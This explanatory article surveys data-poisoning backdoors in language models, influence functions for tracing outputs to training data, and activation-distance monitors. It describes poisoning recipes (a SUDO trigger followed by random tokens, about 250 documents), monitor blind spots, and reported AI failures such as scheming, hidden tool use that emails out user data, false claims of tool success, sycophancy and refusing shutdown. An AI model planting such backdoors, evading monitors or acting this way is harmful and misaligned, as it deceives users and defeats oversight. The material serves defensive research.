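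Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 pieces of clean text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the tokens are, and a rise of 50 already means noticeably damaged text.

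With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at all sizes with 100. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore worked equally well when the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was a partner in the study, published charts of how the backdoor developed during training. Larger models were no better protected in these runs. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the smallest model needed roughly 150 to 250. With 250 poisoned documents in total, the smallest model also ended up with the weakest backdoor of the four models.

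In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned share directly, from 0.1% to 5%. They continued training a half-trained public model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, with a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

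The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general text model into an assistant. The poisoned examples trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a public model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Souly and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, with the German backdoor, 50 to 90 examples were enough in sets of 1,000 to 100,000. The number does depend on how the training is done. In a set of 1,000, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, the size of each update, cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

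Further training on clean data weakened these backdoors. The German backdoor in Pythia faded slowly once the poisoned examples stopped, at a speed that varied with the mixture of poison. Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples almost completely removed the backdoor from Llama. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, training on 100 examples of German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%, but that defence requires knowing which behaviour to train against.

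The study also leaves open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the long first stage, would survive the full safety training of a commercial assistant. In an earlier study, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survive safety training more often in larger models, but they had not planted the backdoors in pretraining. Anthropic adds that nobody knows whether a constant number of poisoned documents is still enough beyond 13 billion parameters, or for behaviours harder to teach than gibberish.

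### Why the fraction gives no protection

Contamination of 0.00016% is harmless by the standards of robust statistics, but those standards give no assurance that a model trained on the contaminated data is free of a backdoor. Contamination at this level could move the median by only about two millionths of a standard deviation, and the median's breakdown point of one half is more than 300,000 times larger.

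The likely reason is that a median is one summary of all the data, while a language model has to respond differently to different inputs. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they give the model almost no evidence about what should follow it. Poisoned documents make up close to 100% of the training documents that do contain the trigger, and adding a billion other documents doesn't change that.

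The fraction does matter for a model's average quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on mixtures like Huber's, with much larger poisoned shares, and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of $\epsilon$. In the simplest theory that power is 2, because a little contamination moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$ and the loss is flat at its minimum, which makes the extra loss proportional to $\epsilon^2$. The measured power was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues attribute this to heavy tails, the rare but genuine extreme values that worried Hampel.

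With $\epsilon = 0.0000016$, $\epsilon^2$ is less than three parts in a trillion. Even if the true exponent is somewhat lower than 2, an auditor who monitors average performance on clean text has almost no chance of noticing this much poison.

The spectral test has the same difficulty. Poison at a distance of $\delta$ standard deviations adds only $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\delta^2$ to a variance of 1. At the 5% contamination of the CIFAR-10 experiments, the variance doubles when $\delta$ is about 4.6. At $\epsilon = 0.0000016$, doubling it takes

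$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{0.0000016}} \approx 790.$$

That is almost eight times as far out as a typical point in 10,000 dimensions.

Splitting the data into groups, as the spectral test did by class, would help if the poisoned documents ended up in the same group. Training text has no class labels, but an auditor could sort it by topic into, say, 1,000 equal groups. If all the poisoned documents fell into one group, they would make up 0.16% of it, and the required distance would drop to 25. But Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents open with passages from unrelated texts, so sorting by topic could scatter them.

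Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, find a similar square root when they calculate how strong a trigger has to be. Their model is a single artificial neuron that separates two normally distributed groups, and the trigger shifts an input by a distance $\alpha$. If the neuron can use only fixed features, the attack succeeds when $\epsilon\alpha^2$ is large enough, so $\alpha$ has to grow like $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If it can learn a new feature, it learns one that detects the trigger. The attack then succeeds when $\epsilon\alpha^4$ is large enough, so $\alpha$ has to grow only like $1/\epsilon^{1/4}$. If the poisoned share falls from 1% to 0.00016%, the trigger has to become 79 times stronger with fixed features but only 9 times with learned ones. Simulations based on three image collections gave exponents close to both predictions.

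This is a good reason not to judge the danger to a neural network by the theory of linear models. Seddik and Seddik also offer it as a mechanism behind the constant number of documents, but it explains only part of that finding, because in their model a trigger of a given strength still needs a fixed fraction of the data, whether or not the neuron learns features.

### Screening documents one at a time

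If the poison is too rare to show up in the variance, an auditor can try scoring each document separately. Suppose the 260 billion tokens come in 260 million documents of 1,000 tokens each. A detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% would have an AUROC of at least 0.999, but it would flag about 260,000 clean documents along with all 250 poisoned ones. Fewer than one in 1,000 flagged documents would be poisoned, and a person spending a minute on each would need more than 4,300 hours to review them. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

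A developer who only wants a safe model can delete every flagged document without reading it. This removes just 0.1% of the training set, but that 0.1% will include unusual documents that the model may need. The spectral test on CIFAR-10 involved the same tradeoff.

The filter doesn't need perfect recall either. Since 100 poisoned documents were too few, catching 150 of the 250 would have stopped the attack. An attacker can respond by planting more, but the better the filter, the more they have to plant. For 250 documents to remain after filtering, the attacker has to plant 2,500 if recall is 90% and 25,000 if it is 99%.

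Souly and colleagues' gibberish would probably be easy to filter. A run of several hundred random tokens is extremely improbable under any language model, so a filter could catch it even if it flagged only extremely improbable text. The researchers did not test this and leave data filtering to future work. They warn that searching for improbable tokens can produce false alarms, because real text is full of anomalies. Training data collected from the web will contain broken files and badly scanned pages that also look like gibberish.

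Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, would stop an attacker who posts one page 250 times. It would not catch these poisoned documents, since each contains different random tokens, but a search for rare strings that recur in unrelated documents might find the trigger. A second detector can also re-examine whatever the first one flags. If it too has a false positive rate of 0.1%, and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's, only about 260 clean documents remain alongside the 250 poisoned ones, few enough for a person to read in a day or so. In practice the mistakes will overlap, because both detectors are likely to flag a strange but harmless document.

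Poisoned documents can also be readable text. For the German backdoor, Souly and colleagues inserted three Latin words into ordinary text and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. A filter that removed every page containing two languages would also remove a lot of good text.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poison that looks even more ordinary, in the form of public discussion that favours one of two entities. A clean model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured entity 55.3% of the time. This rose to 58.3% when the poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens and to 73.9% at 0.1%. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, removed most of the effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

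Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any pages into the training set, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. Both points are reasonable, but moving second only helps a defender who has some idea of what to look for.

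### Harmful data that are not outliers

In all these attacks, the planted text contains an example of what the attacker wants the model to do or prefer. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that one model can pass a trait to another even through data that have no visible connection with the trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with public models. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the wolf, and then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, and asked about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each. Before fine-tuning,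 8.9% of the model's answers mentioned wolves. Afterwards, up to 50.4% did in settings that used the model's standard system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation.

Document screening finds nothing here, because every training example is an ordinary list of numbers. An estimator with a breakdown point of one half doesn't help either, because it assumes that most of the data are good. The whole training set came from the teacher, so the contamination fraction is 100%.

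The trait must still leave some statistical mark on the numbers, or the student could not learn it. Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to tokens where the teacher's choice differs from the one the student would have made. The effect disappeared when they excluded those tokens from training. This makes subliminal learning a distributional failure in the training data. An auditor might detect it by comparing the teacher's lists with a reference sample, such as lists from the same model without the instruction, but could not do so from the teacher's lists alone.

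Subliminal learning is also fragile. Cloud and colleagues found that it requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when that set was of moderate size, and it vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under its usual one. An auditor who tested under the wrong prompt would therefore miss the trait. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to pass on a trait.

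Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers don't want.

Even a correct list of the poisoned examples would not show how dangerous they are. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little or no effect on their own can create a backdoor when clean examples are added to the training set. The damage increased even though the poisoned examples stayed the same and their share of the data fell. In robust statistics, diluting the bad points lowers the guaranteed limit on the error. Souly and colleagues had already shown that dilution may not help, but their results did not show that it could do harm.

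The experiments used small models and purpose-made data, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. They do show that the harm from a set of examples can depend on the rest of the training data, as well as on the number and share of poisoned examples. If an auditor trains a test model on a suspicious batch alone and the model behaves well, the batch may still be dangerous in the full training set.

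## Tracing a model's behaviour to single training examples

An auditor who has seen a model misbehave can ask which training examples caused it. An example is a cause if the model would have behaved differently without it. Retraining without the example would answer the question, but this takes a full training run per example. The influence function gives an approximate answer from the existing model. It is the rate at which an estimate changes when one data point gets slightly more weight. Unlike a test on a suspicious batch alone, it measures each example's effect in the presence of all the others.

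### From regression diagnostics to neural networks

In the 1970s, R. Dennis Cook and other statisticians began using influence to check whether a fitted regression equation depended on one or two observations. Their data sets were tiny. One had 24 observations, fitted with a 10-parameter model. Koh and Liang (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

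Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss, a number that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ predicts the example $z$ badly. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ with the smallest average loss over $n$ examples. If $z$ gets a little extra weight $\epsilon$, those parameters move at the rate

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ points in the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters towards a better fit of $z$. The gradient is usually large for examples that the model fits badly. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how sharply that loss curves upwards in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse makes the move small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because the other examples constrain the parameters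 there, and large in directions where the loss barely curves.

Each example starts with weight $1/n$, so removing one means setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Multiplying the resulting shift by the gradient at a test example gives the predicted change in the loss on that test example:

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^T\, H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta).$$

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Take the line $y = \theta x$, the loss $\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$ and the four points (1, 2), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 1.5). The first three lie exactly on $y = 2x$. The best fit to all four is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the $x^2$, which is $15/10 = 1.5$. The effect of removing (2, 1.5) follows in four steps:

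1. The gradient at that point is $-x(y-\theta x) = -2\,(1.5-3) = 3$.
2. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is $10/4 = 2.5$.
3. The influence is $-3/2.5 = -1.2$.
4. Removal multiplies this by $-1/4$, so $\theta$ should rise by 0.3, to 1.8.

Refitting the line to the other three points gives $\theta = 2$, a rise of 0.5. The estimate is too small because the Hessian still includes the deleted point, which contributes 4 of the 10 units in the sum of the $x^2$. In this model the estimate always falls short by exactly that share, here 40%. If the three good points each appeared 100 times, the share would be 4/604 and the estimate would be 0.7% too small. The formula is therefore most accurate when no single example matters much, and less accurate for the influential examples that an auditor wants to find.

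Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with real retraining on images of handwritten digits. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with a single best solution, the predictions closely matched the retraining results. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, they tested the 100 training images that the formula rated most influential for one misclassified digit. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

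They then used it in a small audit of a model trained to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital. Before training, they deleted 20 of the 24 young children from the data, so that three of the remaining four were readmitted. The model misclassified many other children. The cause wasn't clear from the fitted coefficients, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the feature for being a child. But when they computed each training patient's influence on the prediction for one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

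An attacker can use the same derivative. Koh and Liang used it to find imperceptible changes to the training images of a network that distinguished dogs from fish. They targeted 591 test images. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 57% of them, and changing ten flipped all but one. They retrained only the last layer, which is a simple model, and used a different altered training set for each test image. The altered images looked normal but had moved far in the network's feature space, so a distance test on activations might have caught them.

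### What breaks in a deep network

The formula assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the Hessian can be inverted. Deep networks violate all three assumptions. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, as Breiman found with his 32 solutions, so retraining without an example may produce a different solution for reasons unrelated to that example. If the loss is completely flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse. Researchers handle this by damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. The Hessian's size is another obstacle, since a model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries.

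*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared two rankings of training examples, one by estimated influence and the other by the measured effect of removing each example and training further. On handwritten digits, the correlation between the rankings was 0.87 for a network with about 2,600 parameters and 0.22 for ResNet-50, which has thousands of times as many. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the correlation for ResNet-50 was 0.36. The correlation also depended heavily on training details. In a tiny network that classified iris flowers, it was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it.

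These figures also somewhat overstate the agreement, because they cover only the examples with the highest estimated influence. When Basu and colleagues tested less influential examples on the smallest digit network, the agreement was much worse.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images. But retraining is itself an unreliable check at this size. Training the model for two more passes over all the images, with none removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. A single training image is unlikely to have an effect nearly that large. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes the problem as noise added to every measured effect. It points out that all test questions share the same retrained model, so their errors are correlated. Asking that model more questions therefore doesn't average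 the noise away.

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) removed most of this noise. They trained 32 language models with 124 million parameters, in matched sets whose models were identical to the last bit until step 200 of 9,536. At that step they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch with a row containing a chosen 194-token passage. Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage of ordinary prose gave each of its tokens about 4% more probability than models that had seen a different passage. This held for both prose passages and all eight random seeds. By the end of training the difference was too small to detect.

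The single row moved the parameters 44% as far as a change of random seed does, but had no detectable effect on how well the model predicted other text. An auditor who measured influence by how far the parameters moved would have called the row very important. The row appeared very early in training, though, and the effect of one near the end would have had less time to fade.

### An accurate answer to another question

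Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining in neural networks to three differences. Retraining usually starts from scratch, while the formula starts from the trained model. The formula's damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Most training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so a retrained model partly reflects the extra training. Approximation errors, from the linear approximation and the rough inversion of the Hessian, contributed much less.

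They concluded that the formula approximates something else, which they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(\theta,x_i),\,f(\theta^s,x_i)\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2,$$

where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at the end of training, $f$ is the model's prediction, and $D$ measures how far the new predictions depart from the old ones. In words, the model should get worse on $z$ while changing its other predictions and its parameters as little as possible.

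Bae and colleagues deleted random training examples one at a time from a set of handwritten digits. The table shows the rank correlation between the influence estimates and the change in test loss, measured both ways.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | PBRF |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.76 |

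The correlations with retraining are even lower than Basu's, probably because Bae's group retrained from scratch and deleted random examples instead of the most influential ones.

Whether the PBRF is good enough depends on the audit. It can find mislabelled examples, because a wrong label visibly conflicts with the rest of the data however the effect is measured. It can't support the claim that a model would not have produced some output if a certain document had been left out of training, because that claim is about retraining, and the values in the middle column are close to zero.

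### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to four language models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. The paper approximated the Hessian by treating each layer as independent of the others. A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ parameters, so its part of the matrix has $(MP)^2$ entries. The paper used EK-FAC, which approximates this part from two smaller matrices: an $M \times M$ matrix of how the inputs vary together and a $P \times P$ matrix of how the gradients at the outputs vary together. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC then measures the curvature again along each of the $MP$ directions given by the two smaller matrices, which corrects some of the error.

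Computing a gradient for every training text would still take as much computation as training the model again. Grosse and colleagues sometimes searched only the 10,000 texts that shared the most distinctive words with the output they were studying. At other times they compressed the gradients of many outputs so that they could compare all of them with at least 10 million texts in a single pass.

One of the outputs was a chatbot's refusal to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential texts only shared phrases with the refusal, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which the computer Hal talks with the crew before a separation, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Larger models showed such thematic connections on other questions too. But influence fell to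 almost zero when the key phrases of a training text appeared in the opposite order, which surprised the researchers.

The influence scores had very heavy tails. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of texts supplied 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. For three of the outputs, the curve that best fitted the largest scores has an infinite standard deviation, so a z-score would be meaningless, which was Hampel's worry about incomes. Still, the outputs apparently came from a great many texts, each with a small effect. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of a text would multiply the probability of the whole output by about 2.7, and no text reached 1 for any of the eight outputs plotted.

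All of this depends on the scores being right. Grosse and colleagues checked them against the PBRF, on models no larger than 810 million parameters, but left open how well the PBRF describes actual training. The thematic matches make the scores look plausible but don't confirm them, since a good search engine would also return texts on the right theme.

Backdoors would be hard to trace this way. If one of Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents were removed, the other 249 would very likely work just as well. Removing any single document therefore has almost no effect, even though together the documents are the whole cause. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) lists this redundancy among the weaknesses of influence functions, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) also finds that redundancy lowers performance. Influence scores might still rank the poisoned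 documents near the top, but the auditor would first need an example of the bad output, which means already knowing the trigger.

### Predicting the result of retraining

The most accurate method so far, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), treats training as a chain of updates and differentiates the final loss backwards through every one, without using the Hessian. Adding up the contributions of an example's weight at each step gives its exact influence, even if the loss has no single minimum or training has not finished.

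They tested the method by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the actual loss with the predicted one. The rank correlation between the two was 0.96 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, when fine-tuned to follow instructions. Earlier methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than chance on Gemma. This gives serious reason to doubt the 52-billion-parameter results, although fine-tuning a small set of added parameters differs from pretraining.

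The high figures depend on several conditions. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed all the randomness in training, so MAGIC predicts how one particular run would have gone with different data. An auditor of an existing model needs this kind of prediction, but making it requires the full training data and the ability to replay the run, which only the developer has. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of the examples, and many standard procedures don't. Explaining each of the model's predictions takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. And because 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, the test is stronger evidence that the scores are right on average than that any individual score is right.

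In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed to audit many predictions. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of several predictions, and a few well-chosen combinations are enough to estimate how training examples influence each prediction. They tested this on a similar image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

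Other recent papers test whether the top-ranked examples are the right ones. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) removed the 20, 50 or 100 texts that its method ranked highest and retrained from scratch. This hurt the model's prediction of the target passage more than removing texts picked by keyword search or two rival methods, but the test covered only four passages. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* checked its rankings with 270 retrained models of 67 million parameters each, but cautions that this check doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. High-scoring examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

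Gemma-2B is the largest model in these studies for which anyone compared predictions with retraining, and it is far smaller than the models companies deploy. For a deployed model, a list of influential documents is a reasonable place to start reading, but it isn't yet evidence of what caused an output.

### Rare examples that a model needs

Suppose the list is correct and an influential document is very unlike the rest of the training data. A robust estimator would give that document less weight, but there is a strong argument that a learned model should give it more.

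In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman defined a model as memorising an example if it gives that example's label after training on it but probably would not have otherwise. Many statisticians regard this as fitting noise, but Feldman argued that the main difficulty in natural data is usually a shortage of examples of rare cases, because images and text have long tails of unusual instances that together make up a large share of the data.

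Kinds of object that are individually rare can together account for a measurable share of a model's errors. Suppose there are 10,000 training pictures and 1,000 rare kinds of object, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being in any given picture. About 368 kinds will appear exactly once in the training set, and those kinds will make up about 3.7% of later pictures. If nothing else in the data reveals their labels, a model that treats every one-off picture as an error will get most of that 3.7% wrong. The model can't distinguish in advance which one-off pictures are errors, and memorising a wrong label does little harm if nothing like that picture comes up again.

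Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this in 2020 by training many image classifiers on random subsets of the data and comparing those trained with a given example to those trained without it. Deleting the most memorised examples reduced accuracy on new images more than deleting the same number at random. They also found memorised training images that each helped the model with one similar test image. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) examined the same question in language tasks, using influence functions to measure memorisation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can combine rare things it has memorised to handle combinations that were not in its training data.

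The argument has limits. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), memorising wrong labels can do harm when there are many of them, and it is unclear how far the assumptions of Feldman's theory apply to typical data sets. The theory also concerns mistakes, while a poisoned example can do far more harm than the frequency of its trigger would suggest.

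Deleting unusual text can also harm the people who write it. Dodge and colleagues (*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, 2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text whose makers had removed every page containing a word from a banned list. They estimated that this removed about 42% of the pages in African American English and about 6% of those in white-aligned English. This is indirect evidence, because a word list isn't an outlier test. But a test that measures distance from the bulk of web text would have a similar bias, because most of that text isn't written in a minority dialect.

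A robust statistician can accept all of this, since the practice from Cook onwards has been to inspect influential points. Koh and Liang did so in an experiment on 4,147 emails, after switching the "spam" label on a random 10%. They scored each email by its influence on its own prediction, simulated a person checking the emails from the highest score down, and corrected the wrong labels instead of deleting the emails. This repaired the data with fewer checks than taking the emails at random or in order of loss.

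Inspection is essential here because the score can't distinguish errors from useful rare examples. The review *SoK* (2023) explains that both mislabelled examples and useful rare ones have a large influence on their own predictions. The useful ones also have a large influence on at least one test example, so an auditor can measure that too, but only if the test set contains the rare case. If the test set were mostly standard English, a page in a minority dialect would look useless, even though a person reading it would see nothing wrong with it.

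## Distance-based detectors on language-model activations

Influence functions can only help an auditor explain a failure that someone has already noticed. To catch failures while a model is in use, a developer can run a monitor that scores every conversation and flags suspicious ones. The usual monitor is a safety classifier, a model trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe. It may miss kinds of failure that were not in its training examples. A distance-based detector needs no examples of failure. It compares the activations from each new conversation with those from a reference sample of normal conversations, and flags the conversation if its activations are too far from the reference sample.

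### Fitting the detector and setting a threshold

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, built a typical detector in four steps:

1. Run many safe conversations through a language model. For each one, record the final layer's activations at the last token, when the model has processed the whole conversation.
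2. Compute the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of these activations.
3. Score each new conversation by the Mahalanobis distance of its activations from $\mu$, in units of the reference sample's spread in each direction.
4. Score a separate set of safe conversations and put the threshold where a chosen share of them, here 1%, lies above it.

Feng and colleagues had 2,160 safe conversations for the last step, so about 22 of them were above the threshold.

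If activations were normally distributed, an analyst could calculate the threshold in advance instead of setting it by counting how many safe conversations exceed it. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, each layer's activations at one token are a list of 3,584 numbers. Normal data in that many dimensions typically lie about $\sqrt{3584} \approx 60$ from their mean, and 99% of them lie between 58 and 62. Feng and colleagues report typical distances of 50 to 100. Counting safe conversations gives the right false positive rate whatever the shape of the data, but only for conversations like the ones counted.

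The covariance is harder to estimate. With 3,584 dimensions it has about 6.4 million distinct entries, far too many to estimate from a small reference sample. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use only 200 clean examples. They record how the activations change from each layer to the next and compute one distance per layer. They treat the dimensions as independent, so they need only a mean and a standard deviation for each. With 28 to 48 layers, there are few enough distances to combine using a full covariance matrix. An example that helped to fit this matrix gets too small a distance, so they score each example against a matrix fitted to the other 199 and set the threshold from those scores.

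The evaluation covered 56 combinations of a model, a task and a backdoor attack. On average, 0.7% to 4.2% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model. The monitor blocked 12% to 16% of clean prompts, above the 10% target. These averages exclude two combinations in which about 77% of attacks still succeeded. In both, the model gave backdoor-like answers even to clean prompts, so the activations from clean and triggered prompts nearly overlapped. The model already behaved abnormally on the clean text used as the reference sample.

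### Seven failures left out of training

A fair test of such a detector needs failures it was not prepared for. These are hard to find for existing safety classifiers because their developers trained them on vast collections of unsafe text. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on a restricted data set. They took prompts from a public collection, had a language model write answers at different levels of harm, and used a second model to sort the results into safe and unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of the training data and used those as test sets. The resulting benchmark is called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

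The table shows recall with Gemma 2 9B at a false positive rate of 1%. The last column gives results for a perplexity detector, which measures how unpredictable a conversation is to a model fine-tuned on safe conversations.

| Failure | What the assistant does | Classifier alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
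| Missing-tool deception | Claims success with a tool that failed or doesn't exist | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | Runs a tool, for example to email out the user's data, without telling the user | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans harm in its written reasoning, and how to avoid detection | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
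| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Steers the user towards self-damaging choices | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8% for the classifier alone, 44.8% with Mahalanobis distance and 45.7% with both detectors. These averages include an eighth test set, of unsafe conversations like those in training, where the classifier alone had 90.8% recall. Excluding that set, the averages over the seven new failures are 31.3%, 38.1% and 39.2%. The detectors help about as much, but the best combination still misses about 60% of the conversations. Jailbreaks and scheming account for about 60% of the gain from Mahalanobis distance.

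Missing-tool deception shows why the gain can be so small. In one test conversation, a user asks for a gym playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant congratulates the user on the new playlist. The same answer would be normal if the tool had worked. A person can see the problem by comparing the error message with the answer, but the conversation as a whole looks like thousands of harmless ones. The perplexity detector is further limited because it averages over all tokens, which dilutes the effect of one false sentence.

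The detector also depends on labelled failures, even though its mean and covariance come from safe conversations alone. The figures above use activations from a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original Gemma model instead, adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 38.8% to only 39.4%. Almost all the benefit therefore came from features the classifier had learned from the labelled conversations.

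### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on harmless but unusual conversations. The classifier alone flagged none of them. With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4%, although its false positive rate on ordinary safe conversations was still 1%. With perplexity added instead, it flagged 10.9%.

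Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference sample reduced the 98.4% to 7.6% and left the average recall at 44.8%. This is probably because the added samples stretch the estimated spread in the direction of Swahili text, so other Swahili conversations no longer look distant. This masking is useful here, but 20 unnoticed examples of a real failure could hide that failure in the same way, so somebody has to read the samples before adding them.

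Feng and colleagues base much of their case for these detectors on how easy such corrections are. They argue that developers will never foresee every failure, that harmless oddities can be added to the reference sample once checked, and that some extra false alarms may be worth accepting to catch a catastrophe. The detectors also need little compute. With both detectors, a monitor based on Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 36.7% recall, while a classifier alone based on the 32-billion-parameter version, about 20 times as large, averaged 36.0%.

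Average recall with both detectors rose with model size in the Qwen family, from 36.7% to 38.8% and then 43.5%. In the Gemma family it rose from 34.8% at 2 billion parameters to 45.7% at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest Gemma model needed different training settings. They expect the upward trend to continue in larger models, but three sizes per family is weak evidence for that, especially given the drop in Gemma.

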